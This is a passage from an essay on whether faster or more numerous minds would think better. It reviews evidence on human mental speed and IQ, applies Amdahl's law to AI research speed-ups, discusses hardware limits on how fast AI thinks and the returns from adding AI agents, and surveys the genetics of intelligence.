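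Another explanation is that the bottleneck results from the brain's flexibility. People can connect almost any signal to almost any response as soon as someone explains the rule. In Zylberberg and colleagues' computer model, a network of simulated neurons acts as a router, linking the senses and movements that the current task needs. The senses work in parallel and can hold a result in memory, but the router sets up only one connection at a time, and the model produces delays much like those in people. In a related explanation, Sebastian Musslick and Jonathan Cohen (2021) propose that a brain learns new tasks faster when it uses the same representations for many tasks, but that those tasks interfere with each other if it attempts them together.

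These accounts explain why adding neurons would not help, and the router could also explain how the long steps of deliberate thought arise. Zheng and Meister similarly speculate that switching between thousands of small tasks in a day may occupy the billion or so neurons in the prefrontal cortex. Nobody has yet identified such a router in a human brain. If flexibility requires taking turns, a redesigned mind might have to take turns too, though many separate minds could still work at the same time.

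### Reaction time, inspection time and IQ

If thinking has to pass through a slow channel, people with a slightly faster channel might think better. Francis Galton, who was interested in ability, was measuring reaction times in the 1880s. The idea fell out of favour after 1901, when Clark Wissler found a correlation of only −0.02 between reaction time and marks among students at Columbia University. But he had timed each student only a few times, and the students were all fairly able, both of which weaken the measured correlation.

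Later studies found a modest link between intelligence and mental speed. Leah Sheppard and Philip Vernon (2008), in *Intelligence and Speed of Information-Processing*, combined 172 studies covering more than 53,000 people and found an average correlation of −0.24 between intelligence and the time people took on tests of mental speed. The correlation is negative because people with higher intelligence scores tended to take less time.

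The correlation between reaction time and intelligence tends to be larger when the task involves a choice and the sample is drawn from a whole population. For *Reaction Times and Intelligence Differences* (2001), Ian Deary, Geoffrey Der and Graeme Ford tested 900 people aged about 56 in the west of Scotland. Intelligence test scores correlated at −0.31 with the time people took to press a button when a signal came on, and at −0.49 when they had to pick the right one of four buttons.

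Inspection time tests don't require quick responses. A screen shows two vertical lines, one clearly longer than the other, and then covers them with another pattern. People can take as long as they like to say which line was longer. Their inspection time is the shortest display at which they are still usually right. In a meta-analysis, Jennifer Grudnik and John Kranzler (2001) found that inspection time correlated at −0.30 with IQ, or −0.51 after they corrected for unreliable tests and for samples with too narrow a range of ability.

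Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance in one measure that a person could predict from the other:

| Measure of speed | Correlation with test scores | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed speed tests (Sheppard and Vernon) | −0.24 | 6% |
| Inspection time, uncorrected (Grudnik and Kranzler) | −0.30 | 9% |
| Inspection time, corrected (Grudnik and Kranzler) | −0.51 | 26% |
| One button (Deary and colleagues) | −0.31 | 10% |
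| Four buttons (Deary and colleagues) | −0.49 | 24% |

With a correlation of −0.30, people who are one standard deviation faster than average have a mean IQ of 104.5, but their scores vary almost as much as everyone else's. If we picked two people at random, the faster one would have the higher IQ about 60 per cent of the time.

Some of the correlation may come from the intelligence tests. A test with a time limit rewards quickness directly. In 2002, Oliver Wilhelm and Ralf Schulze found that mental speed was more closely related to timed reasoning tests than to untimed ones.

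### What a reaction time measures

A short reaction time need not mean that anything in the brain runs faster. Many psychologists use a model by Roger Ratcliff in which the brain gathers noisy evidence for two answers until the total for one reaches a threshold. If the evidence favours the right answer at an average rate *v*, the threshold is *a*, and the units make the noise equal to 1, then

chance of a right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−2*av*))

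average decision time = (*a* ÷ *v*) × tanh(*av*)

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 and levels off at 1. Someone with *v* = 1 and *a* = 1 is right 88 per cent of the time and takes 0.76 seconds. Doubling *v* raises accuracy to 98 per cent and cuts the time to 0.48 seconds. The slower person could also reach 98 per cent by doubling the threshold, but would then need 1.93 seconds, four times as long.

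The person with the higher *v* is quicker and more accurate because the evidence is clearer, which could be due to attention, less noise or a better-organized memory. Studies that fit this model to people's responses, such as one by Veronika Lerche and colleagues (2020), find that people who score higher on intelligence tests tend to have a higher *v*.

The model also helps to explain why intelligence is more closely related to people's slowest responses than to their fastest. In a 2019 meta-analysis, Anna-Lena Schubert found that intelligence correlated at about −0.18 with people's fastest response times and −0.33 with their slowest. A low *v* lengthens the slow responses most, and lapses of attention would do the same. The weaker correlation for the fastest responses suggests that IQ does not mainly reflect a person's top speed.

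### Faster neurons and faster brain responses

In *Large and Fast Human Pyramidal Neurons Associate with Intelligence* (2018), Natalia Goriounova and colleagues studied living tissue that surgeons had removed from the temporal lobes of a few dozen patients to reach diseased areas deeper in the brain. Patients with higher IQ scores tended to have neurons with longer and more complex dendrites, the branches that receive signals. Dendrite length accounted for about a quarter of the variance in IQ.

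Their neurons were also faster in one sense. When a neuron fires repeatedly, each new spike tends to rise more slowly than the one before, but in patients with higher scores the spikes stayed steep. In the team's simulations, neurons with steep spikes could follow rapid changes in their input more precisely. This is different from firing more often or sending signals down an axon sooner. The sample was small, and nearly all the patients had epilepsy or a tumour, so the size of the relationship among healthy people is very uncertain.

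Two older studies tested the simplest version of the speed hypothesis, that faster nerves lead to faster reactions, which in turn lead to higher intelligence. Edward Reed and Arthur Jensen (1992) estimated how fast signals travelled from the eyes to the back of the brain in 147 male students by dividing the length of the head by the delay of the brain's response. This estimated speed correlated at 0.26 with scores on a reasoning test. In 1993 they reported that choice reaction time also correlated with intelligence, but that the two measures of speed appeared unrelated to each other. This counts against the idea that fast nerves raise scores by speeding up reactions, although head length is a crude estimate of the length of a nerve pathway.

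*Is General Intelligence Little More Than the Speed of Higher-Order Processing?* (2017) reports by far the strongest relationship. Schubert, Dirk Hagemann and Gidon Frischkorn recorded electrical brain responses from 122 people during simple tasks. The earliest responses to a signal, as the brain registers it, did not distinguish people who scored higher on intelligence tests. Later responses, which reflect attention, evaluation and memory, came sooner in higher scorers. The speed of these later responses explained about 80 per cent of the variance in general intelligence.

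That figure describes statistical factors, which keep only what several measurements have in common, and a single brain response predicts much less. An estimate this high from 122 people is also likely to shrink in a larger study. The difference between early and late responses is still evidence against the idea that able people have faster wiring throughout the brain, since that should have made their early responses come sooner as well. A late response can also come sooner because the person needed less processing to work out what the signal meant, in which case its speed is a result of ability.

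### Slower on hard problems

*Learning How Network Structure Shapes Decision-Making for Bio-Inspired Computing*, by Michael Schirner, Gustavo Deco and Petra Ritter (2023), found that people with higher intelligence scores were quicker at completing easy visual patterns but took longer over hard ones. The data came from the Human Connectome Project, a large American brain-scanning study whose participants completed patterns of increasing difficulty.

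Schirner and colleagues then built computer models of the brains of 650 participants. In the simulations, the decision-making circuits settled on an answer too early when activity in different regions was less synchronized. More synchrony let them hold competing evidence for longer before deciding. In Ratcliff's terms, this resembles a higher threshold, which helps when evidence builds up slowly.

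A more ordinary explanation is that people who see no way to solve a hard pattern may guess quickly, usually wrongly, and move on, while those who are making progress keep going. The simulations describe a mechanism that could work, but they can't rule this out. Either way, the time someone spends on a hard problem is a poor measure of thinking speed, because it also depends on when they decide to stop.

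### Whether speed causes ability

The best argument that speed causes ability comes from the psychologist Timothy Salthouse, who set it out in 1996 to explain why reasoning declines with age. People have to hold partial results in mind while they work out the next ones, and these fade. If partial results last two seconds, someone who takes 400 milliseconds a step can combine five results, while someone who takes 500 can combine only four. A small loss of speed could then make some problems impossible to solve.

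Experiments have given this idea little support. In *Faster, but Not Smarter* (2018), Schubert and colleagues gave people nicotine, which sped up some of their mental processing but didn't improve their scores on an intelligence test. This result is weak evidence against the idea by itself, because even if the correlation of 0.30 were entirely causal, making people faster by a fifth of a standard deviation would raise IQ by only about 0.9 points, which a small experiment would miss.

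ACTIVE, a trial of mental training for Americans aged 65 and over, was much larger. Karlene Ball and colleagues (2002) reported that people who practised fast visual tasks improved on them by nearly one and a half standard deviations, but their reasoning didn't noticeably improve. If speed affected reasoning as strongly as the correlation suggests, reasoning should have risen by more than 0.4 standard deviations, or over 6 IQ points, a gain that would have been easy to detect in groups of about 700. A defender of Salthouse can reply that the training made people better at particular tasks without making their brains faster.

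In *Perceptual Speed Does Not Cause Intelligence, and Intelligence Does Not Cause Perceptual Speed* (2005), Michelle Luciano and colleagues used data from Australian and Dutch twins to test whether either trait causes the other. If speed caused intelligence, any gene or experience that made people faster should also raise their intelligence scores. That would produce a different pattern of correlations between twins than if the same genes affected both traits. Shared genes fitted the data better.

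A shared cause is therefore the most likely explanation for most of the correlation. Some people's brains seem to handle information more cleanly and attend more steadily, which makes them both quicker on easy tasks and better at hard ones. Speed may still contribute a little, as Salthouse describes, but his idea has never been fully tested because nobody has found a way to speed up every step of a person's thinking at once.

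## What a thinker gains from more speed

How much a mind gains from thinking faster depends on how much of its time it spends thinking rather than waiting, and on whether many slower minds could share the thinking instead.

### Chains that a crowd can't shorten

Many people can share the work of adding up a million numbers, even though each addition seems to need the total so far. One person keeping a running total needs 999,999 additions in a row. Half a million people could each add one pair of numbers, then half as many could add pairs of the results, and so on, until they had the total after 20 rounds.

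A logic circuit is much harder to divide among several people. It consists of gates, each of which receives signals that are either on or off and sends out one signal. An AND gate sends "on" only if both of its inputs are on. In the Circuit Value Problem, someone knows the wiring and the starting signals and has to find out whether the last gate is on. One person can work through the gates in order. In a circuit a million layers deep, a helper who starts at layer 600,000 has to wait until all the earlier layers have been worked out. The helper could instead prepare an answer for every combination of signals that might arrive, but 100 signals have about 10³⁰ combinations.

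*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) calls problems of this kind inherently serial. The idea comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by how the work grows with their size. The class P contains problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size. The class NC contains problems that a reasonable number of processors working together can solve in very few rounds, as with the 20 rounds for a million numbers. The Circuit Value Problem is "P-complete", meaning that a computer can easily turn any problem in P into a question about a circuit. A fast parallel method for circuits would therefore give a fast parallel method for every problem in P. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists, but nobody has proved that it doesn't.

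Liu and colleagues argue that mathematical reasoning, physical simulation and sequential decision-making all include inherently serial problems, and that parallel hardware is fundamentally limited in solving them. However, P-completeness applies to the hardest cases, and some problems can be solved without working through every step. Astronomers can calculate the date of an eclipse a century ahead without simulating each day until then, but weather forecasters have to simulate each hour before the next. A thinker usually can't tell in advance whether a problem has such a shortcut.

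### Amdahl's law

Most jobs include some work that can't be sped up. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out how severely that work limits the speed of the whole job. He was writing about computers with many processors, but the same arithmetic applies to a faster mind.

Suppose a job takes one unit of time. A share *p* of it is work that becomes *s* times faster, and the remaining 1 − *p* takes as long as before. The new total is (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*, so the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

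*S* = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If a mind thinks 1,000 times as fast and thinking takes up 80 per cent of the time a job needs, the whole job gets done 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.0008), or about 5, times as fast. If thinking takes up 99 per cent, the job gets done 1 ÷ (0.01 + 0.00099), or about 91, times as fast.

| Share of the job that is thinking | Gain from thinking 1,000 times faster | Gain from infinitely fast thinking |
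|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 80% | 5 | 5 |
| 95% | 20 | 20 |
| 99% | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 500 | 1,000 |

The last column is 1 ÷ (1 − *p*). *Why Adding More AI Agents Makes Your Team Slower* uses this limit to warn software developers that if 5 per cent of a task has to be done in order, no number of AI agents (AI systems that work through tasks on their own) can finish it more than 20 times as fast. For a job that is 80 per cent thinking, speeding up the thinking a millionfold instead of a thousandfold makes a negligible difference.

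### Whether 2 per cent is plausible

In his 2017 reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky guessed that AI researchers who thought 1,000 times faster might make progress 50 times faster. Amdahl's law shows how much of the work he must have assumed to be thinking. Setting *S* to 50 and *s* to 1,000 gives

(1 − *p*) + *p*/1,000 = 1/50

and therefore *p* = 0.981. Only about 2 per cent of the work can be of a kind that faster thinking leaves as slow as before. In a project that now takes two years, that comes to two weeks.

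A mathematician who thought fast enough might finish a two-year project in less than two weeks. A medical researcher whose project includes a six-month experiment could finish at most 4 times faster, because thinking faster doesn't shorten the experiment. News India Times' *The AI Folks Don't Seem to Understand Intelligence*, an opinion column, argues that intelligence might improve a cancer researcher's hit rate but can't shorten the years that living systems take to respond. The column also cites the historian Alex Wellerstein's calculation that the Los Alamos laboratory, where physicists designed the atomic bomb, accounted for 4 per cent of the Manhattan Project's cost, and the plants that produced uranium and plutonium for 80 per cent. These figures measure cost rather than time, but faster physicists would still have had to wait for the plants.

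Yudkowsky excluded new experiments in physics and biology, so his guess covers only researchers who experiment on computers. Even they can wait weeks or months for a large model to train. His guess about researchers is also hard to reconcile with his other guess, that processors 1,000 times as fast would speed up ordinary researchers by a factor of 5 at most. For a factor of 5, computing would have to take up 80 per cent of the work. If thinking takes up 98 per cent, computing can take up at most 2 per cent, and the gain from faster processors would be far below a factor of 5.

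Amdahl's law assumes the job stays the same, but faster researchers could get around the limit by changing how they work. Yudkowsky expected them to choose smaller experiments that finish sooner. If experiments now took up 30 per cent of a project, they would need to take about a fifteenth as long to reach his factor of 50. The researchers could also run fewer experiments. At 1,000 times human speed, a researcher has the equivalent of 83 years each month to study earlier results before choosing the next test. If that much thought reduced a series of ten experiments to five, it would halve the waiting.

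So how plausible the guess is depends on how far thought can replace experiment. It is reasonable for theoretical work. It seems optimistic for AI research, because some methods that work in small models fail in large ones, and researchers can't always tell which methods will fail until they train a large model. In medicine, a factor of 50 would require simulations good enough to replace most trials, and nobody has such simulations.

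Economists who study automated research have found a similar effect. In one scenario modelled in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), AI becomes very productive at the tasks it can do, but the set of tasks that only humans can do shrinks too slowly. Those human tasks make up a growing share of the effective cost of research, until they determine its pace. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that research output tends to rise by less than the speed-up on individual human tasks, since labour is only one input to research.

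### Why a gigahertz chip doesn't think a billion thoughts a second

Yudkowsky and Soares derived their 10,000-fold speed-up from how fast transistors switch. Existing AI systems fall far short of this. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a forum post written when the H100 was Nvidia's latest AI chip, explains why. The clock of such a chip ticks more than a billion times a second, but one tick is too short for any useful piece of thinking. Fetching a number from the chip's nearest memory takes about 30 ticks, and fetching one from the next nearest takes 200 to 350.

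Language models spend most of their time multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. On the A100, the chip before the H100, even the smallest multiplication took about 4.5 microseconds. One that used the chip efficiently took about 100 microseconds, or some 140,000 ticks. A large model had around 100 layers, each with at least two multiplications that had to happen in order. So the time for each token, the word or piece of a word that a model produces at each step, was at least

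200 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds

which allows 50 tokens a second. The model can't start on a token until it has the one before, so this is a limit on serial speed. During the same 20 milliseconds the chip can serve many other users, which raises its total output but doesn't make any one answer arrive sooner.

The figure of 50 tokens a second is now out of date. In May 2025 Cerebras, which makes chips the size of a dinner plate, reported serving Meta's Llama 4 Maverick model at about 2,500 tokens a second. OpenAI said in February 2026 that a smaller version of its coding model produced more than 1,000 tokens a second on Cerebras chips. Hardware companies reached these speeds largely by keeping more of a model's numbers close to the circuits that use them and by dividing each multiplication among more circuits. The estimate of 100 microseconds assumed that chips would be used efficiently,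 but customers can pay for less efficient use to get more speed.

When Anthropic introduced a fast mode for its Claude Opus 4.6 model in February 2026, it charged six times the usual price per token for up to 2.5 times the speed. At top speed, running one fast agent for an hour therefore cost about as much as running 15 ordinary ones.

### How fast a machine could think

An engineer who works on AI chips replied to the forum post, arguing that the real limit is much higher. A company could build a separate multiplier for every connection in a model instead of reusing a few multipliers. The engineer estimated that a model with 175 billion connections would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100 and could run one to two million times faster than the brain. The engineer didn't expect anyone to build it, because slower systems that share their hardware earn far more from the same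 silicon.

The post's author objected that signals would have too far to travel. A chip with 10¹⁵ multipliers, about as many as some estimates of the brain's connections, would cover around two square kilometres. Light takes about 3.3 microseconds to cross a kilometre, so such a chip could not keep all its parts in step more than 300,000 times a second. That is 300 times the engineer's figure for the brain, a large speed-up but far from a million-fold one. The engineer answered that designers would use thousands of separate chips, with each group handling one layer. This avoids the need for a single clock for the whole machine, but a signal still has to travel from each layer to the next before the next token can begin.

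A rough calculation suggests that the speed of light doesn't rule out a mind a million times faster than a human's. If a step between neighbouring neurons takes 10 milliseconds, a mind running 1,000 times faster has 10 microseconds for it, during which light travels 3 kilometres. At a million times human speed, the step takes 10 nanoseconds and light travels only 3 metres, so the mind would have to be compact.

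Heat is a more serious problem. The forum post estimates that the brain does about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second, roughly what an H100 can do, but the chip draws 700 watts and the brain 20. At the H100's efficiency, a mind doing the brain's work 1,000 times faster would need 700 kilowatts, which is modest for a data centre. At a million times, it would need 700 megawatts, as much as a large power station produces, and would have to shed all that heat from a machine a few metres across. Estimates of the brain's computing power vary enormously and chips are getting more efficient, so these figures could easily be wrong by a factor of 100. Even so, a thousandfold speed-up looks much easier than a millionfold one, and by Amdahl's law it already brings most of the gain on most jobs.

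### Tokens are not thoughts

An English token averages about three-quarters of a word, so 50 tokens a second is nearly 40 words a second. People read silently at about 4 words a second and speak at about 2.5. Fifty tokens a second is therefore about nine times as fast as people read, although the forum post calls it "not too far from human reading speed". A model that produces 1,000 tokens a second writes about 190 times as fast as people read.

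This doesn't mean that the model thinks 190 times as fast, because a token can be a comma or the crucial step of a proof. Models often write out reasoning that a person would do silently, and a person can see without words that a chess move loses. A model that needs 60,000 tokens to solve a puzzle takes 20 minutes at 50 tokens a second, so someone who solves it in 10 minutes thought faster. Smaller models produce tokens more quickly, but the tokens are usually worse.

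The post goes too far in the other direction when it concludes that the models of its time did not think faster than humans in any meaningful sense. It argues that the brain does enough arithmetic to run a language model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. But the total amount a system computes doesn't determine how soon it finishes. No brain can run a language model that fast, just as an orchestra can't finish a symphony sooner by adding musicians.

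A better measure is the time a person and a machine need to do the same job equally well. Even this depends on the hardware. In 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue played about as well as Kasparov at normal tournament speed. According to the forum post, programs on ordinary computers could match the top players then only if they had vastly more time.

Dwarkesh Patel says today's AIs are about 10 times as fast as people. Noah Smith quotes this figure in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, along with Patel's claim that an automated researcher who never stops would do roughly 50 times as much work a week as a human one. The weekly figure follows fairly closely from the speed figure, since a week has 168 hours and a working week about 40. The speed figure is less well supported, because a model's speed relative to a person varies so much from task to task.

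### One fast mind or many slow ones

Yudkowsky took Kasparov's victory over the World team in 1999 as a sign that human minds combine badly. Kasparov had no advantage in speed, though, since both sides had at least a day for most moves. The World team, which chose its moves by vote, lost only after 62 moves and four months, and it had chances to draw until late in the game. Kasparov said he had never put as much effort into any other game. Most of the voters would have lost to him quickly on their own, so the team's numbers and organization helped it play far better than its typical member.

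Chess also shows why one fast thinker can gain more than a crowd with the same total speed. A player has roughly 32 moves to choose from, so looking one move further ahead multiplies the positions to examine by 32. If 50,000 people divide these positions among themselves and don't communicate, they see about three moves further than one person, because 32³ is 32,768. A single player who thinks 50,000 times faster can use the results of one line to skip others. For instance, after finding a reply that refutes a move, the player needn't examine any other replies to it. At best, this roughly doubles how far ahead a player can see by examining a given number of positions, so the fast player sees up to about six moves further. The crowd could do better by sharing what it finds, but its members would then have to wait for one another.

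Both gains are small compared with a factor of 50,000. Speed helps more than numbers here, but a poor player would gain more from better judgement of which moves deserve attention than from either.

### What more agents add

AI companies can increase the number of AI agents much more easily than their speed. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" with millions of minds, each more capable than a Nobel Prize winner and much faster. In October 2026, the futurist Ramez Naam concluded on Noahpinion that extra agents help solve many problems sooner but do much less to help a system solve harder problems.

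Naam distinguishes several kinds of diminishing returns. If output grows as the number of agents raised to a power *a*, doubling the output takes 2^(1/*a*) times as many agents. That is 4 times as many when *a* is 0.5, 32 times when it is 0.2 and 1,024 times when it is 0.1. With logarithmic returns, each tenfold increase in agents adds the same amount of output. Naam thinks the clearest evidence on larger teams shows that returns are logarithmic or worse and may stop altogether, though he wishes there were more data.

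A simple model shows how logarithmic returns can arise. Suppose each agent works alone and has a chance *q* of solving a problem. The chance that at least one of *n* agents solves it is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If each agent has a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem, at least one of 100 agents will solve it 63 per cent of the time, and at least one of 1,000 almost always will. If each agent's chance is one in a million, 1,000 agents will succeed about once in a thousand attempts. So *n* agents can usually solve the problems on which each agent's chance is well above 1/*n*. If there are as many problems with a chance near one in a thousand as near one in a hundred, and so on down, each tenfold increase in agents adds about the same number of solvable problems. More copies of a model don't help if a problem needs an idea that no copy would ever have.

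Adding agents can also make performance worse. Google Research's *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* compared five ways of organizing agents, using models from three companies. On financial analysis, which splits easily into parts, a team with a coordinator did about 80 per cent better than a single agent. On a planning task where each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent. *Do More Agents Help?* likewise found that gains shrank as a team grew, until the overhead of coordination began to lower its performance. The best team size depended on the task. These results fit the distinction between sums and circuits well.

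Naam's most striking figure comes from OpenAI, which used 124 times as many tokens per researcher while running only 1.6 times as many experiments. As a power law, that would make *a* about 0.1. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the supply of chips may have limited the number of experiments. The extra tokens could then have gone into designing better experiments, which a count of experiments would miss.

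The obvious case against Naam is OpenAI's September 2026 announcement that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work* reports that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, sending 2.7 million messages and producing 130 billion tokens of output. If all the agents ran throughout, each produced about 41 tokens a second and sent a message about every 20 minutes. They mostly worked alone, at a speed that the old forum estimate would have allowed. Together they did as much work as a single agent would do in about 100 years.

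People had split up the problem before the agents began, with some groups trying to prove that the equations always behave well and others trying to prove that they don't. A computer could then check the proof, so one success among thousands of failures was enough. Naam answers that the number of agents only measures how many were running. Without runs of 100 or 1,000 agents to compare, nobody knows whether the last 9,000 made any difference.

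### A reply to Naam

Someone could accept all of Naam's curves and still reject his conclusion, because the curves describe copies of today's models organized as they are today. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) observes that many teams of agents depend on elaborate written instructions and expects this to change, which it has begun to do. Doubleword's *The swarm that designs itself* describes a system from the Chinese company Moonshot in which one model learns through practice how to divide a job among helpers. Moonshot reported finishing 4.5 times sooner this way, but the figure is the company's own, and Naam already accepts that AI can gain speed.

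Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, which may be why adding more of them achieves so little. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, draw on formal models and research into human groups to argue that deep breakthroughs should come from varied groups of agents rather than a single superintelligent one. In the simple model above, variety matters because an agent with a different approach may have a reasonable chance of solving a problem that none of the others can solve.

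In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) agrees with Naam that at any given time there is a limit to how many researchers can do useful work at once. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, make and test improvements in sequence. But the limit can rise as tools improve. He expects the switch from human to machine researchers to bring a large one-time jump in how many can work together, partly because, as Bostrom argues, a copy starts with everything the original knew. He also thinks developers could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, although today's AI teams are much less varied.

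Naam's curves also hold the quality of each agent fixed. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, argues that AI research resembles the areas where models have improved fastest, because it also has results that a computer can check. If each generation of agents is better than the last, a company doesn't need large gains from adding copies. A better agent has a higher *q* on every problem, including problems that a million copies of its predecessor would have failed to solve.

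Some evidence comes from practice. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR estimated the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up. Anthropic had most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent figure removed from the public version, so outsiders have to take that figure largely on trust.

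Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't show how far the acceleration will go. By Amdahl's law, that depends on how much of the work AI can speed up. If research goes twice as fast because AI has made half of the work almost instantaneous, it can't get much faster until AI can do some of the other half. But if AI has made 99 per cent of the work about twice as fast, research could still speed up by another factor of 50.

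More agents can't remove the waiting in either case. Trammell points out that training runs and experiments contain computations that depend on earlier ones. Extra chips therefore allow more experiments to run at once, but only faster chips make each one finish sooner. To find out how many agents are useful, he suggests giving increasingly large groups the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed time.

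## Why people differ in ability and how far biology could go

Faster thinking and more workers achieve little if none of the minds involved is good enough to solve the problem. How much better a mind could get depends partly on why people differ in ability. Grace suspects the differences come from damage, while Deutsch suspects they come from learning. Geneticists can now check parts of both ideas.

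### Thousands of tiny effects

The oldest evidence comes from twins. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds grow up in equally similar surroundings, doubling the gap between their correlations gives a trait's heritability, the share of its variance that genetic differences account for. The physicist Stephen Hsu lists twin studies of general ability from several countries in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014). The British correlations are 0.67 for identical twins and 0.43 for fraternal twins, so

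heritability = 2 × (0.67 − 0.43) = 0.48

*Imputation of fluid intelligence scores reduces ascertainment bias and increases power* (van den Berg, Malawsky and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of 0.6 to 0.8 for other twin and sibling studies.

Heritability describes differences among people in one population under the conditions they live in, and sets no limit on what better conditions could do. Height is highly heritable, yet Europeans grew almost two standard deviations taller in about a century as food and hygiene improved. Intelligence test scores also rose in the twentieth century. Hsu points out that American adults in 1900 had only about seven years of schooling.

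To find the genes involved, researchers read people's DNA at millions of places where single-letter differences are common, and test at each place whether people with one version score slightly higher. In the largest such study of intelligence so far, published on 5 October 2026, van den Berg and colleagues combined data on 490,700 people and found 620 separate variants associated with test scores. A common variant typically shifts a score by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. About 172,000 of the people had never taken the test, so the team estimated their scores from 82 other facts about them. These estimates probably reflect some influences other than ability, as the team acknowledges.

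Common genetic variants accounted for 23 per cent of the variance in scores among people who took the test at their first visit. The test has only 13 questions, and people's scores on two occasions correlate at about 0.6. If the other 40 per cent or so of the variance is noise unrelated to genes, common variants account for 0.23 ÷ 0.6, or about 38 per cent, of the differences in whatever the test measures reliably.

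### Comparing brothers and sisters

A genetic variant can be correlated with high test scores without causing them. For example, parents who carry it might also own more books. Siblings, however, grow up with the same parents, and King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict* describes the genetic differences between them as almost random, a "Mendelian lottery". If the sibling who inherits more of the variants linked to high scores tends to do better, the family's circumstances can't be the reason.

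Researchers make this comparison with a polygenic score, which adds up a person's genetic variants, weighting each by its estimated effect. Such scores predict up to 11 per cent of the variance in cognitive abilities among unrelated people, according to *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs* (Lin, Procopio and colleagues, 2025). They predict less within families. In *Genetic associations between non-cognitive skills and academic achievement over development*, the effect of a cognitive score on school achievement fell by more than a third when measured between siblings. A sibling who scored one standard deviation higher did 0.20 standard deviations better at school at age 7 and 0.23 better at 16. Squaring those figures gives roughly 4 to 5 per cent of the variance.

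Polygenic scores predict so little partly because researchers have only rough estimates of each variant's tiny effect. With exact values, the scores could predict much more. An earlier within-family study that van den Berg and colleagues cite implies that common variants directly cause about 19 per cent of the variance in test scores, not far below the figure for unrelated people.

So genes cause some of the differences in ability, but these studies don't show how. A variant could improve a brain's circuits, or it could make a child enjoy reading and so learn more. The results are therefore consistent with Deutsch's reply to the twin studies, that genes can act through what people learn, but they don't support his claim that people could all learn the same things if they wanted to enough.

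### How much is damage

Grace's rocket-car analogy fits people with certain rare, damaging gene variants well. Van den Berg's team looked for genes in which such variants are associated with unusually high or low scores, and found 26. In all 26, the variants were associated with lower scores, usually by a quarter to a whole standard deviation. Doctors already knew that 14 of these genes can cause developmental disorders, but the results hardly changed when the team excluded people with a recorded diagnosis. Some carriers apparently have no diagnosis but score lower than they would without the variant.

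Only about 2,000 people in a sample of about 438,000 carry these variants. If a fraction *f* of people each lose *d* standard deviations, the loss accounts for *f*(1 − *f*)*d*² of the variance. Even if each carrier lost a full standard deviation, the loss would account for about half of one per cent of the variance.

Many more rare variants could affect intelligence in ways that nobody can yet detect individually. *Genomic analysis of family data reveals additional genetic effects on intelligence* used data from about 20,000 members of Scottish families to estimate how much the standard DNA chips miss. Variants that the chips track poorly explained over half of the genetic variance in intelligence. These variants include rare mutations and duplicated or missing stretches of DNA, and not all of them are necessarily harmful.

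The evidence against Grace's idea is weaker than it first looks. *The total burden of rare, non-synonymous exome genetic variants* counted the rare variants in people's protein-coding DNA and found no link with ability in childhood or old age. But the count covered only about 36,000 variants on a chip, and a chip can only include variants already discovered. *The impact of rare protein coding genetic variation on adult cognitive function* instead sequenced the protein-coding DNA of 454,787 people. It considered only variants with a frequency below 1 in 100,000, or at most nine copies in the sample, and still found 649,321 that cut a protein short. Van den Berg and colleagues confirmed that people who carry more of the damaging kinds tend to score lower.

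Rare harmful mutations are a cause of low scores, and could be a large one, but nobody has shown that they are the main reason most people differ in ability. Present evidence suggests that common variants matter at least as much. Natural selection would have kept a seriously harmful variant rare, so most of the common ones must do little harm or have some advantage.

### A brain with every helpful variant

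If thousands of genetic variants each make a small difference, nobody has ever had all the helpful ones. Hsu concludes that some combination of variants that people already carry would produce a person as far beyond von Neumann as von Neumann was beyond an ordinary person.

The calculation is short. Suppose *N* variants affect ability, each has a helpful version with a frequency of one half, and each helpful copy adds the same small amount. A person has two copies of each gene, so there are 2*N* places for a helpful copy. Filling them is like tossing 2*N* coins. The average person has *N* helpful copies, and the standard deviation is √(*N*/2). The best combination has all 2*N*, which is *N* more than average. Measured in genetic standard deviations, its lead is

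*N* ÷ √(*N*/2) = √(2*N*)

With *N* = 10,000, the average person has 10,000 of the 20,000 possible helpful copies, and the standard deviation is about 71. Someone with all 20,000 would be about 141 standard deviations above the mean. Hsu suggests von Neumann might have been six standard deviations above it, which corresponds to about 10,424 helpful copies. The number of births needed, on average, to produce one person with all 20,000 by chance is about 6,000 digits long.

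The figure of 10,000 is a rough estimate. Hsu compared the DNA of several thousand people and found that pairs one standard deviation further apart in ability differed at about 40 more places. The noise in this comparison was larger than the signal, so he is more confident that *N* isn't much above 10,000 than he is in the number itself. A figure of that size is plausible, though. According to *Whole-genome sequencing analysis of anthropometric traits in 672,976 individuals*, researchers have found 12,111 common-variant associations for height, which explain about 40 per cent of its variance.

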